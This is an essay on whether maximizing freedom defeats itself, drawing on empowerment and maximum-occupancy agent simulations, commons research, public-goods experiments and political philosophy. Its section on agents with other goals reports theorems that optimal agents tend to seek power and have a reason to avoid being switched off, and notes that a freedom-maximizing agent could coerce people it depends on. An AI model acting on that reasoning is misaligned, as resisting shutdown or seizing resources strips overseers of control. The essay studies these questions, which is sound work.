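Quinn's forum essay *What am I fighting for?* measures a freedom by the number of steps it involves, which it calls the freedom's order. Someone on a basic income who wants to go jet-skiing has to work first, so this freedom has order two. Playing the piano beautifully has order four, because they have to work, buy a piano, practise and then play. On this measure, a town with seven brands of toothpaste is no freer than a town with three. The measure would also solve the problem of the hundred colours of car. But Quinn admits that the order depends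 on how finely we divide the steps. Buying a piano could count as one step, or as three if we separate choosing it, paying for it and moving it into the house.

Quinn then imagines an agent that wants to maximize its own autonomy, lives in an infinite environment and can plan its whole life before acting. Whenever it compares a final outcome with a further decision, it picks the decision, so it plans forever and never acts. Quinn proposes that individuals stop maximizing their own autonomy and settle for options that are good enough, while society tries to raise the highest order of freedom that people can reach.

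This solution abandons the goal for individuals, which the example doesn't require. A walker who never wants to run out of forks in the road can set off immediately, as long as she knows the next stretch leads to another fork. She is stuck only if she has to complete an endless plan first. Planning can also reduce her options. Quinn cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that agents with limited computing power can do worse with more options, because evaluating the options uses up computation.

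The man with the voucher is harder to defend. Many people would say that freedom is valuable only as a means, so a voucher is worth no more than the things it can buy. An agent that wanted only freedom would then be making the miser's mistake of treating a means as an end. Carter's argument about people whose aims may change doesn't help here, because this agent will never want anything except options, so it has to value them for their own sake. That goal is odd but not incoherent, since the man can rank his outcomes clearly and gets what he wants by leaving the voucher in the drawer.

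Even if he valued a continuing flow of choices instead of a stock of them, he would have a reason to spend the voucher only if he counted the choices he actually made. If he counted what he could choose each month, the unspent voucher would keep giving him the same thousands of options. Researchers have built simulated agents of both kinds.

### Agents that count what they could do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single quantity that could guide any animal or robot, in place of a separate goal for each task. They suggested that sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each brings more options. They also drew on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players realized that having more available moves is usually an advantage.

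Their measure comes from information theory. It treats an agent's actions as a message sent into the world, which the agent's sensors later receive, perhaps in garbled form. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, measured in bits:

E = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterward, and I(A; S) is how much information S gives about A. E is the maximum of I(A; S) over every way of choosing the actions. If each action has a definite result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can reach and tell apart.

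Suppose a machine has four buttons, and each reliably lights a different lamp. Someone at the machine has 2 bits of empowerment, because 2² = 4. If the wires are cut, she has 0 bits, although she can still press any button. If two buttons both light the red lamp and the other two both light the green one, she has 1 bit. She also has 1 bit if the lamps are arranged in a circle and each button lights either its own lamp or the next one, with equal probability. In that case, she can be sure of getting different results only if she uses every other button.

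These calculations assume that the agent chooses all its actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to people's power over what a robot and its surroundings do, and lets each action depend on what has happened so far. This is more realistic, since people look before they cross a road, for example.

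Salge, Glackin and Polani's (2013) review of empowerment describes how the measure works in a maze of 100 cells. At each step, the agent can move in one of four directions or stay still. In five steps, it can reach about 11 cells from the worst position and about 46 from the best. An agent that maximizes empowerment heads for the position from which it can reach the most cells. Once there, it has no reason to leave, because empowerment counts only what the agent could do.

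If the agent could plan 100 steps ahead, it could reach every cell from every other, so all positions would be equally good. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because gods who know everything and can do anything have to act through weaker figures to find anything worth doing. They conclude that empowerment can guide an agent only if there are limits on what it can do and sense. This reason for constraints differs from the one in the numbered argument, because nothing collapses when an agent can do everything. The agent just has no way to increase its freedom further.

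Empowerment also doesn't determine which differences between options matter. An agent whose sensors register colour gets 6.6 bits of empowerment from choosing among 100 colours of the same car, but 1.6 bits from choosing among a car, a train and a bicycle. If its sensors don't register colour, the choice of car colour gives it zero bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining a sensor that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

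A robot that moves smoothly can reach infinitely many positions, so its empowerment would be infinite without some limit on precision. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe learning for mobile agents, adds a little noise to each result to keep the number finite. The amount of noise changes the number of bits, but not which states have the most empowerment. An agent can therefore have a definite best position even when its measured freedom depends on an arbitrary noise level.

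### A force toward more futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, tried to derive intelligent behaviour from a physical principle. They defined a force that pushes a system toward states from which it could follow a wider variety of paths within a fixed time. The force is F = T∇S, where S is the entropy, or variety, of the possible paths, ∇S points in the direction in which S increases fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) compares this to a gas in equilibrium. The principle treats every available future path as equally probable, just as every arrangement of the gas particles is equally probable.

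Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* reports that in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre, and a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung up and balanced upside down. Hewitt (2013) explains in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* that the pendulum has a greater variety of possible movements from that position. Wissner-Gross and Freer also modelled two puzzles based on tests of animal intelligence. In one, a disc used a smaller disc to free a third from a narrow tube, and in the other, two discs pulled on a string together to bring another disc within reach. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute told Inside Science that their paper was provocative and "not science as usual."

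In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) argued that the principle doesn't explain the simpler results. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's examples, random noise disturbs the system equally wherever it is. Each time step therefore adds the same amount of entropy to the path, so the total doesn't depend on the starting point. If no starting point offers more varied paths than another, the force is zero. Similarly, a player who rolls a die ten times has about 60 million possible sequences of rolls, wherever her piece stands on the board.

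The particle could behave differently if the walls destroyed it, but in these simulations it bounced off them. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the particle or the pendulum. He also considered a version with continuous time, in which the entropy is infinite unless we measure it relative to some other process. Wissner-Gross and Freer hadn't specified one. If he is right, the simulations are weak evidence that seeking open futures produces intelligent behaviour, because something besides the stated principle must have moved the particle.

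### Agents that use their options

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed an objective that rewards agents for using their options. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to do as many different things and visit as many different states as it can over its whole future. At each step, it earns

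α × (entropy of its actions) + β × (entropy of the states that follow)

and it adds these up, giving each step g times the weight of the one before, as the driver at the bridge did with years. An agent that picks equally among four actions earns 2 bits for the first term, and one that always does the same thing earns 0. The weights α and β determine how much the two kinds of variety count. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that entropy is the only measure that gives more credit for rarer paths, varies smoothly with their probability and adds up from step to step.

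The man with the voucher would now spend it, because a purchase chosen at random from 1,000 equally useful things scores about 10 bits when he makes it, while an unspent voucher scores nothing. This version of the flow of choices removes the paralysis, but it makes freedom look a lot like randomness. Someone who picked cafés by lottery would score well, while a woman who eats at the same café every day because she loves it would score nothing for that choice.

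The objective also rewards disorder outside the agent. In one experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of four rooms "noisy", so that an agent inside it jumped to a neighbouring position at random whatever it did. Agents with a higher β spent more time there, while more far-sighted agents spent less because they couldn't reliably reach food. Empowerment doesn't reward such noise. If only the agent's own actions count, having two buttons that do exactly the same thing scores higher than having one, a mistake that empowerment also avoids.

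### Eating to keep choosing

An agent that maximizes variety isn't told to survive, but it can't choose anything once it dies. The table compares some simple lives, counting only the agent's own actions, with g set to 0.9.

| Life | Choice at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Enters a hall with 100 doors, each leading to a sealed cell | 6.6 bits once, then nothing | 6.6 |
| Follows a path that forks in two at every step | 1 bit forever | 10 |
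| Chooses among four actions at every step, never eats, and starves after five steps | 2 bits for five steps, then nothing | 8.2 |
| Chooses among four actions at every other step, and eats in between | 2 bits and 0 bits alternately, forever | 10.5 |

The hall offers by far the widest choice at any one moment, but a life there is the worst of the four. The agent that eats gives up half its opportunities to choose and still ends up with more choice than the one that starves. If g were below about 0.86, the agent would do better by starving.

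Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated agents in a building with four rooms and food in a corner of each. An agent lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it had none left. The maximum occupancy agent wandered through all four rooms while it had plenty of energy. When it was running low, it went to the food with little or no variation. A second agent, which was rewarded for eating, spent most of its time near one food source. A third, which moved at random, died before it had explored much of the building.

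In another test, a simulated maximum occupancy mouse often lured a cat into chasing it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded just for being alive ran clockwise 90% of the time. The maximum occupancy mouse avoided the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when close to starving. A four-legged robot in a simulator also learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump, though the only rule was that falling or rising too high ended the run. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added food and the possibility of starvation, the robot went straight to the food and then wandered off.

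*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the maximum occupancy principle as a reversal of the usual account, in which curiosity evolved because it helps animals obtain rewards. Under this principle, food and safety are means to further exploration. According to the paper, the agents appear purposeful because they value long-term variety, which restrains their tendency to maximize variety at every step.

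Maximizing empowerment also gives an agent a reason to survive. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximizes empowerment tries to avoid death. But it can only avoid dangers it foresees. An agent that looks five steps ahead and stands ten steps from food won't notice it will starve until it is too late. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put a five-step empowerment agent in their building, it went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. They concluded that their own agents behave more richly, but the comparison favoured their agents, which could take their whole future into account.

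*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) let agents rearrange blocks in a world modelled on Minecraft. The agents changed their surroundings to suit what their bodies could do. An agent whose only aim is to have options can therefore have a reason to build structures as well as preserve them.

These simulations count against the claim that an agent with no aim except its own freedom must destroy the conditions of its freedom. The agents in the building ate without being told to, because starving would have left them with no options. But the researchers gave those agents an accurate model of a small world. The four-legged robot had to learn by trial and error, but a simulator can restart after every fall. In the real world, a fall might destroy an agent before it could learn to avoid falling.

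### Other people's dead ends

An agent whose only aim is its own freedom of action also has no general reason to protect anyone else. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an agent that shared its world with a pet and could open or close a fence by pressing a lever. The fence never blocked the agent itself. When only the variety of its own actions counted, the agent pressed the lever because that gave it one more thing to do. It left the fence open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time confined to the area where it had started.

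When the variety of the resulting states counted as much as the variety of its own actions, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gave up some variety in its own actions to let the pet move more freely. But the pet moved at random, and the agent valued its movements only as a source of variety. An agent with this aim would value a frightened dog running in all directions more than one that had chosen to sleep.

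Agents that maximize their own empowerment can also come into conflict. In some of the worlds studied in research that Salge and colleagues review, one agent could gain only what another lost, while in others selfish agents all ended up with a lot of empowerment. In one simulation, each agent could sense only how crowded its surroundings were, so it needed neighbours to have anything to sense, but also space to move. Populations that evolved to maximize each agent's own empowerment formed organized groups, even though no agent cared about the others.

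Quinn hopes that self-interest will lead to something similar among people. Someone with capable colleagues has more interesting options, and one person's invention can benefit many others, so even a selfish person has a reason to want others to be free. This is a good argument for educating possible inventors, but it gives much less reason to help people who are too old or ill to be useful, and it can even favour coercion. An agent that depends on a farmer for food has a reason to keep the farm going, but also a reason to stop the farmer from leaving. If a machine could grow the food instead, the agent would have no reason of this kind to care what happened to the farmer.

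### Agents with other goals

Agents that want something other than freedom may also try to keep their options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved results about this tendency in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose a corridor forks, with a single room on the left and a hall leading to three others on the right. The agent can settle permanently in any of the four rooms and cares only about where it ends up. If each room is equally likely to be its favourite, it will turn right three times out of four. With 99 rooms on the right, it would turn right 99% of the time.

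Being switched off, like the single room on the left, leads to one outcome. Staying on may lead to many, so most possible goals give an agent a reason to stay on. The same reasoning applies to gaining money or control over other resources. Turner and colleagues defined power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, and showed that in many environments keeping that ability is the better choice for most goals.

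The theorems apply to agents that know their environment completely and always choose the best action. The clearest results also require a very far-sighted agent and a kind of symmetry in the environment, in which the larger set of outcomes contains a match for each outcome in the smaller one. "Most" refers to a count of possible goals. It isn't the probability that a particular machine will seek power, because developers don't pick goals at random. For example, an agent successfully trained to want the room on the left will always turn left.

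*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later relaxed some of these assumptions. It extended the results to agents that don't always choose the best action, provided that changing their goals can redirect them toward many different outcomes. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thought the claim might not predict much, because we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thought it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

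An agent with another goal would leave the hall once it found the room it wanted, and wouldn't mind losing access to the others. An agent that maximized empowerment would stay in the hall, while a maximum occupancy agent would keep wandering as long as it could get out of the rooms again. Neither would seek a final destination, so neither would ever have enough options. Both would always have a reason to avoid being switched off, but no reason to protect a road or a court that only other people used.

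## Do societies become less free when they remove constraints?

People in a society mostly share their roads, pastures and courts. Even those who care only about their own freedom therefore have some reason to maintain these shared resources, but each may still gain by leaving the work to others. Whether a society becomes less free when it removes a constraint thus depends on what its members do next. Researchers have studied fisheries, laboratory games and a country that lost its government. They mostly measured things like fish, rice and money instead of freedom, so their results are relevant here only if people whose fishery or canal fails have fewer options afterward.

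### An open pasture

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known modern argument that freedom ruins what it depends on in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). He imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the money he gets for it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing. Each therefore gains by adding animals, but all of them lose if everyone does. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." The drivers whose overweight lorries wear out the bridge face the same dilemma.

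His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected." He thought people became freer when they agreed to outlaw robbery, because people trapped in a commons are free only to ruin it. But his main concern was population, and he wanted society to end people's freedom to have as many children as they like. Birth rates have since fallen in most countries, usually without the coercion he thought necessary. His model of the herdsman left out people's own reasons for having fewer children.

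Hardin later narrowed his claim. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that an *unmanaged* commons ends in ruin when wealth is limited and desires are unlimited. He explained that a few selfish people can be enough to cause this, because some of their better-behaved neighbours notice that they are losing out and start grabbing a share while they can. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it leaves open who should manage the commons.

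### Fishers and farmers who make their own rules

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, thought that models like Hardin's treated people as prisoners in separate cells. The police keep prisoners apart so that they can't make a deal, but herdsmen can talk to each other and change the rules.

Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies for the few that recorded who used a resource, what rules they followed and the resource's condition. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, although no government managed any of them. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems in the sample, and 18 of those worked well. In Nepal, farmer-run irrigation systems generally grew more rice, shared water more evenly and stayed in better repair than government-run ones, even after the researchers allowed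 for differences in the environment.

These studies show that users can manage a commons without a ruler, but not how often they succeed. Anthropologists are more likely to write about a village that has shared a canal for centuries than about one that farmers left after the canal silted up.

Ostrom disagrees with Hardin more about who should impose constraints than about whether people need them. All the self-organized systems her team studied had rules about who could use the resource and how much they could take, and people who watched for cheats and punished them. Penalties in the long-lasting systems usually started small and grew with repeated offences. A fisher under such a system can't fish as he pleases, though he may have helped write the rules that restrict him.

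She also found that the successes shared no particular rule. Her team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do, and the rules that worked in one place often failed in another. A commons therefore needs some limit on use but can do without any particular one.

A constraint from outside can even make things worse. In an experiment in rural Colombia, people from ten villages played a game in which they chose how long to spend gathering wood in a shared forest. After ten rounds, people in five villages were allowed to talk to each other. The other five got a rule that limited each person's gathering time to what was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a fine for anyone over the limit. Villagers with the rule took more from the forest than those who could only talk. One explanation is that people who would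 have held back out of consideration for their neighbours began to see limiting the harvest as the inspector's responsibility.

The villages Ostrom studied weren't stateless, though. Their systems usually lasted longer when the national government recognized their right to make rules, and few villagers had to defend their canals against an army.

### Paying to punish

Experimenters can remove a rule while keeping everything else the same, which field researchers can rarely do. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each of four players 20 tokens a round. Players could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid all four players 0.4 tokens each for every token put in. Each player ended the round with 20 tokens if everybody kept everything and 32 if everybody gave everything. A player who gave nothing while the others gave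 everything got 44 and left them with 24 each.

In some rounds, players could see what the others had given and then pay to reduce another player's earnings. They punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the less those players had given, although punishing brought them no material benefit. When the same four people played together for ten rounds, about half of the players gave nothing in the last round if they could not punish, while more than four in five gave everything if they could.

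A fine destroys money, so more cooperation doesn't guarantee that players end up richer. In Ostrom's laboratory games, players who could fine each other used the resource better but spent so much on fines that they were worse off overall. Players who could first talk and decide whether to have a system of fines did much better. Those who adopted one earned 90% of the group's maximum possible earnings, even after paying the fines.

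Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment couldn't opt out of being punished. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) gave players that choice. At the start of each of 30 rounds, 12 players each chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Everyone could then contribute up to 20 tokens to their group's project, which multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. In the first group, a member could also spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

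Most players avoided the group with sanctions at first but later moved to it. According to the abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes, the group without sanctions "becomes fully depopulated". That is a slight exaggeration, since 6 of the 84 players were still in it in the final round.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The table shows final-round averages for the original experiment and four of the cities.

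| Experiment | Players who chose sanctions | Tokens given with sanctions / without | Earnings with sanctions / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |

Lo Iacono and colleagues counted five of the seven as successful replications by the standards they had set in advance. In Warsaw and Oxford, the difference in earnings was small enough to be due to chance. Players everywhere gave far more when others could punish them.

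These results support the claim that people do badly without constraints, but they count against the idea that a lack of them leads to a collapse nobody can stop. Most players started with a free choice between the two groups and picked the constraint themselves. They could also leave at the end of any round, which citizens can rarely do.

People sometimes punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a game like Fehr and Gächter's in 16 cities. In some of them, players often fined people who had given more than they did, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines or because they disliked being shown up. This antisocial punishment cancelled the benefit of having sanctions. With punishment available, players gave about 18 of their 20 tokens on average in Boston but fewer than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was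 weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Letting anyone fine anyone therefore had very different effects depending on local laws and norms.

Who does the punishing also matters. In later experiments, Fehr found that antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges chose the sanctions. But somebody has to pay for a judge, and each player would prefer the others to do it. When other experimenters asked players to pay in advance into a common fund to punish free riders, the arrangement caught on only if people who didn't contribute could be punished too.

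### Somalia without a government

Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and for many years nothing replaced it across most of the country. This was a much larger and longer loss of constraint than in laboratory games, which last an hour or two. In "Better Off Stateless" (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare from the government's last five years with the same measures from 2000–2005, and found that 14 had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 years to about 48.5, infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per 1,000 births, and many more people had telephones. But school enrolment and adult literacy fell.

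His explanation was that the old government had been worse than none. Siad Barre's dictatorship seized property, tortured opponents and, in 1988, bombed its own cities in the north. After it fell, clan elders settled disputes under customary law, traders sold livestock across the border into Kenya, and private companies ran the telephones.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. It leaves out the civil war and famine of the early 1990s, which probably killed more than 200,000 people, while the "before" period includes the start of the civil war. Vaccines and mobile phones were spreading through Africa anyway, and Somalis abroad were sending home large sums of money. Part of the north had set up its own government, Somaliland, so some of the people in the statistics weren't stateless. Longer lives also don't show that people were freer, since a trader who has to pay a militia at every roadblock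 may live longer than his father did and still be at the mercy of armed men.

Leeson's evidence suggests that removing a government doesn't always leave people worse off. Barre's secret police were a constraint that only his regime needed. But we can't learn from Somalia what happens when people remove all constraints, because customary law stayed in place. It obliged a killer's relatives to pay compensation, for example, which gave them a reason to restrain him.

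### Groups without leaders

Most anarchists accept this distinction, since they object to rulers more than to rules. Busseniers, in *Self-organization versus hierarchical organization*, a mathematical thesis on anarchism, separates coercion, which forces people to do something against their will, from constraint, which only limits what they can do. A society without a hierarchy can still have structure, because people can coordinate without a leader, for instance by responding to what their neighbours do.

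Busseniers also sees a danger in self-organization. People who work together may build an organization that ends up pursuing its own survival at their expense, and revolutions can turn into dictatorships. Busseniers proposes that people resist every sign of hierarchy as soon as it appears, so that nobody's power grows too large. In a simulation in the thesis, constant opposition of this kind evens out an unequal distribution, though Busseniers warns that simulation results are often difficult to apply to real life. In a real community, this would be a demanding constraint, because members would have to spend a lot of time watching each other and an ambitious person would meet resistance at every step.

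"The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay from the early 1970s by the American feminist Jo Freeman, describes what happens when nobody does this work. Many women's liberation groups had rejected leaders and formal rules because they wanted everyone to take part as equals. Freeman argued that no group lacks a structure for long. In these groups, women who were already friends talked between meetings, agreed with one another and listened to each other more than to anyone else. They became an elite without planning to. Newcomers could tell that decisions were being made somewhere, but they didn't know how to influence them, and they couldn't vote the leaders out because the groups officially had none.

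Freeman suggested that groups openly assign jobs to particular people, make them answer to the members, rotate the jobs and share information widely. She didn't want a return to strict hierarchy. Her evidence came from her own experience in the movement, and she didn't compare informal groups with formal ones, which also have cliques. An anarchist could also reply that a woman who is unhappy in a small voluntary group can leave and start another. That reply is weaker when the group controls something she can't easily get elsewhere, such as the only women's newspaper in town.

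Her argument matters most for the idea of unlimited permission. Nobody in these groups was forbidden to speak, propose a plan or call a meeting, yet the newcomers had much less control than the elite over what happened. Removing the formal rules had taken away the newcomers' best means of gaining that control.

### Is law a cost of freedom or part of it?

Villagers, experimenters and feminists all found that some rules protect people from each other, but philosophers disagree about how to describe this protection. On one view, every law takes away some freedom, and a good law secures more than it takes. Bentham's example of the man tied to a tree fits this view. So does a law against assault, which takes less freedom from a strong man than it secures for his neighbours.

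Pettit, who understands freedom as non-domination, rejects this picture of a trade. Hamilton quotes his image of a person surrounded by doors, who is free only if the doors are open and no doorkeeper can close one whenever he likes. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit compares the institutions that protect people to antibodies. Having antibodies in the blood constitutes immunity rather than causing it later. In the same way, living under effective laws against assault is part of being free from the local bully.

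Pettit also denies that such a law dominates the bully, as long as the people under it control the officials who make and enforce it. The law limits what he can do, as a river would, but it doesn't put him at anyone's mercy. Critics find this hard to accept in the case of prison because, no matter who controls the judge, a burglar jailed after a fair trial under a fair law seems to have lost his freedom in the most obvious sense.

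The two accounts have different consequences for the argument that unlimited freedom defeats itself. If law is a trade, whether repealing a law reduces freedom depends on the law. Repealing the law against assault would probably make people less free overall, while lifting the ban on fishing from the bridge would make them slightly freer. A maximizer has to weigh the gains and losses in freedom for each law, which is difficult because it involves comparing one person's options with another's.

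On Pettit's account, removing constraints can make people less free even if society doesn't collapse. If a town repeals its law against assault, everyone weaker than the local bully immediately becomes less free, even if he never hits anybody. This conclusion is stronger, but like Locke's claim that there is no freedom without law, it is partly true by definition, and it covers fewer cases. It isn't a reason to keep a law that protects nobody. Nor does it support laws whose makers are beyond control, since those laws subject people to a new master. Somalis had plenty of laws under Barre's government but weren't free from domination.

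Whether the players who chose sanctions became freer depends on which of the two accounts we use. If freedom means having options, they may have gained, because most ended up with more money. But they had also joined a group in which anonymous strangers could fine them at will, and the screen shuffled the players every round so nobody could tell who was who. That is close to Pettit's definition of domination, except that everybody had the same power over everybody else. An accountable judge would reduce both the domination and the fines for generous players.

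Hamilton applies Pettit's view to an area where law is weak. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because ring advertisements might otherwise appear on the devices at home and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has already changed his behaviour to suit a company he can't hold to account. Anyone who sees law as a trade-off would say that regulating the company takes away some of its freedom, and that a legislature would have to justify the loss. Hamilton thinks the lack of accountability already makes the man unfree. Regulation would be hard to enforce, since these companies operate across borders and change their products faster than legislatures can act.

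Some philosophers doubt that the source of an obstacle matters so much. In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall borrows Pettit's example of a stranger who says your car may be damaged if you park in a certain place. Whether he is threatening you or warning you about construction work overhead, you lose the parking space. Wall thinks unjust interference does some extra harm because it spoils our relations with other people, so it matters a lot when it comes from a husband or an employer. But few people have close relations with their government. He concludes that even a wrongful law is usually no worse for someone's range of choice than a natural obstacle, provided she can predict how officials will apply it and plan around it. Pettit would reply that she can rely on her plans only if officials can't change the law whenever they like.

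### Does protecting choice mean slowing change?

Wall asks what options a person needs for autonomy, which he understands as leading one's life on one's own terms. He argues that having more options is not always better. A couple who marry give up many future options, but binding commitments are one way people shape their own lives. Some added options also tempt people away from plans they would rather keep.

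Wall then argues that the options a person needs depend on what she has already done. Suppose a man has spent thirty years on a family farm, and competition from larger producers drives it out of business. He may still be free to drive a bus, stack shelves or train as an electrician, so by most lists of basic liberties he has an adequate choice of occupation. But he can no longer live the life he chose, and the longer he has been committed to it, the harder it is to replace. Wall calls options like the one he lost *vital*. He concludes that a society that supports autonomy must be somewhat conservative, because rapid change destroys vital options.

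The numbered argument concerns constraints that a structure needs, but removing an unnecessary constraint can also leave some members of a society much less able to live as they had planned, even if the society doesn't collapse. A tariff on imported food, for example, may be necessary only to some inefficient farms. Removing it makes food cheaper and gives millions of shoppers a little more money to spend as they like, but it can also take away the option that matters most to several thousand farmers.

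Wall distinguishes having an interest in an option from having a claim to it, which would mean that other people have a duty to provide it, so he doesn't think the farmer automatically wins. A slave owner may have built his whole life around a plantation, but nobody has a duty to provide him with slaves. The farmer's case is harder, and Wall offers no method for weighing his interest against the shoppers'. He suggests only that a claim is stronger when the option would be hard to give up and when many other people share an interest in it. But he insists that a society that lets the farms close shouldn't pretend the farmer still has all the options he needs.

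Someone who wanted only to maximize freedom would have to make that comparison somehow. If they counted options, they would probably abolish the tariff, because the farmer would lose one occupation and keep hundreds. They might keep it if they gave extra weight to vital options, but people can become deeply committed to almost any arrangement. If every such commitment justified protection, the country would never change anything, and young people would have to fit their lives around their grandparents' choices.

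Removing a constraint slowly is often better than keeping it. Suppose a district has 400 family farmers, ten at each age from 25 to 64. If the country abolishes the tariff overnight and all the farms fail, 400 people lose a vital option, and the youngest lose it for forty years. If the tariff comes down gradually over twenty years, the 200 farmers who are 45 or older could reach retirement on their farms, and the rest would have time to learn another trade. Shoppers would wait longer for cheap food. Teenagers who had hoped to take over a farm would still lose that chance, though they wouldn't yet have built their lives around it.

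Gradual change doesn't help when what people are committed to can't survive in a smaller form. A minority language may need a certain number of speakers to keep its schools and newspapers going, so the last generation to use it will lose something vital however slowly the others leave. Keeping the language alive might require pressuring the young to learn and use it, which would restrict their choices to preserve their elders' choices. Wall suspects that in a modern society no range of options will be adequate for everyone.

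## Should people be free to do what would end their freedom?

Most people think a couple should be free to give up options by marrying. It is harder to say whether a man should be free to give up all his options by selling himself into slavery. A similar question arises when a party that plans to end elections asks for votes. In both cases, forbidding the act takes away one freedom, but allowing it may take away nearly all the others.

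### Selling oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the law should generally leave people alone when their acts affect only themselves. But he agreed with English law that a contract to become a slave is void, and concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free." He thought people should be left alone because a man's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable or at least bearable, and because he will usually do best by pursuing his own good in his own way. If he sells himself into slavery, he gives up every later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. His staying isn't evidence that he is content, since he can't leave.

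This conclusion is about enforcement. A man may still cook and clean for a master all his life if he wants to, but the law won't force him to return if he leaves. He loses the power to bind himself forever and keeps the choice of whether to stay. Someone who measures freedom by counting options would nearly always call that a good exchange.

The usual objection is that this argument would also justify restrictions Mill rejected. Mill denied that the state may force a sane adult to do something merely for his own good. In the same chapter, he opposed taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get, and he thought that limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation treated workers like children. Yet a drinker can become almost as unfree as a slave. Mill himself said that his reasons had a "far wider application" than slavery. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin developed this thought in "Paternalism"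 (1972), arguing that the state may sometimes interfere with a person to preserve a wider range of freedom for that person.

Mill could reply that a slave contract ends the seller's liberty by its own terms, while most people who enter a pub can still leave it. He could add that closing pubs inconveniences everyone because of the few who drink too much. This reply doesn't cover choices that are certain to kill. Suppose a woman of thirty refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons and will die without it. A doctor who wanted her to have the most freedom over her life would give her the blood by force, because she would gain perhaps fifty years of choices. English and American law generally let a competent adult refuse, treating her freedom as a limit on what the doctor may do to her, even if she ends up with less of it. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher who also saw freedom as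 a limit, wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would even let people sell themselves into slavery.

Someone who wants to increase total freedom can't adopt Mill's rule without exceptions either. Suppose a father can buy his three children out of slavery only by selling himself. No buyer will pay unless the law enforces the sale, so the children remain slaves if it doesn't, whereas enforcing it frees three people and enslaves one. Mill's argument doesn't settle this case, because it concerns only the seller's own liberty. A maximizer would rather abolish slavery, but if he couldn't, he would have to enforce the contract.

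### Promises and the mast

Ordinary promises also remove options, and Mill thought people should generally keep them. But he wanted the parties to be able to release each other, and he doubted that any contract should be irrevocable unless it was about money. He largely accepted, as a legal rule, Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that a promise of personal service should never bind anyone beyond a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring it over. He added that a man who has encouraged someone to build her life around his promise, or who has had children with her, still has moral obligations once he is legally free to leave.

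A promise can create more options than it removes. A woman without savings can open a bakery if she can bind herself to repay a loan. If she could cancel the debt whenever she liked, nobody would lend to her, because her promise to repay would be as worthless as the one Parfit's man in the desert made to pay the driver.

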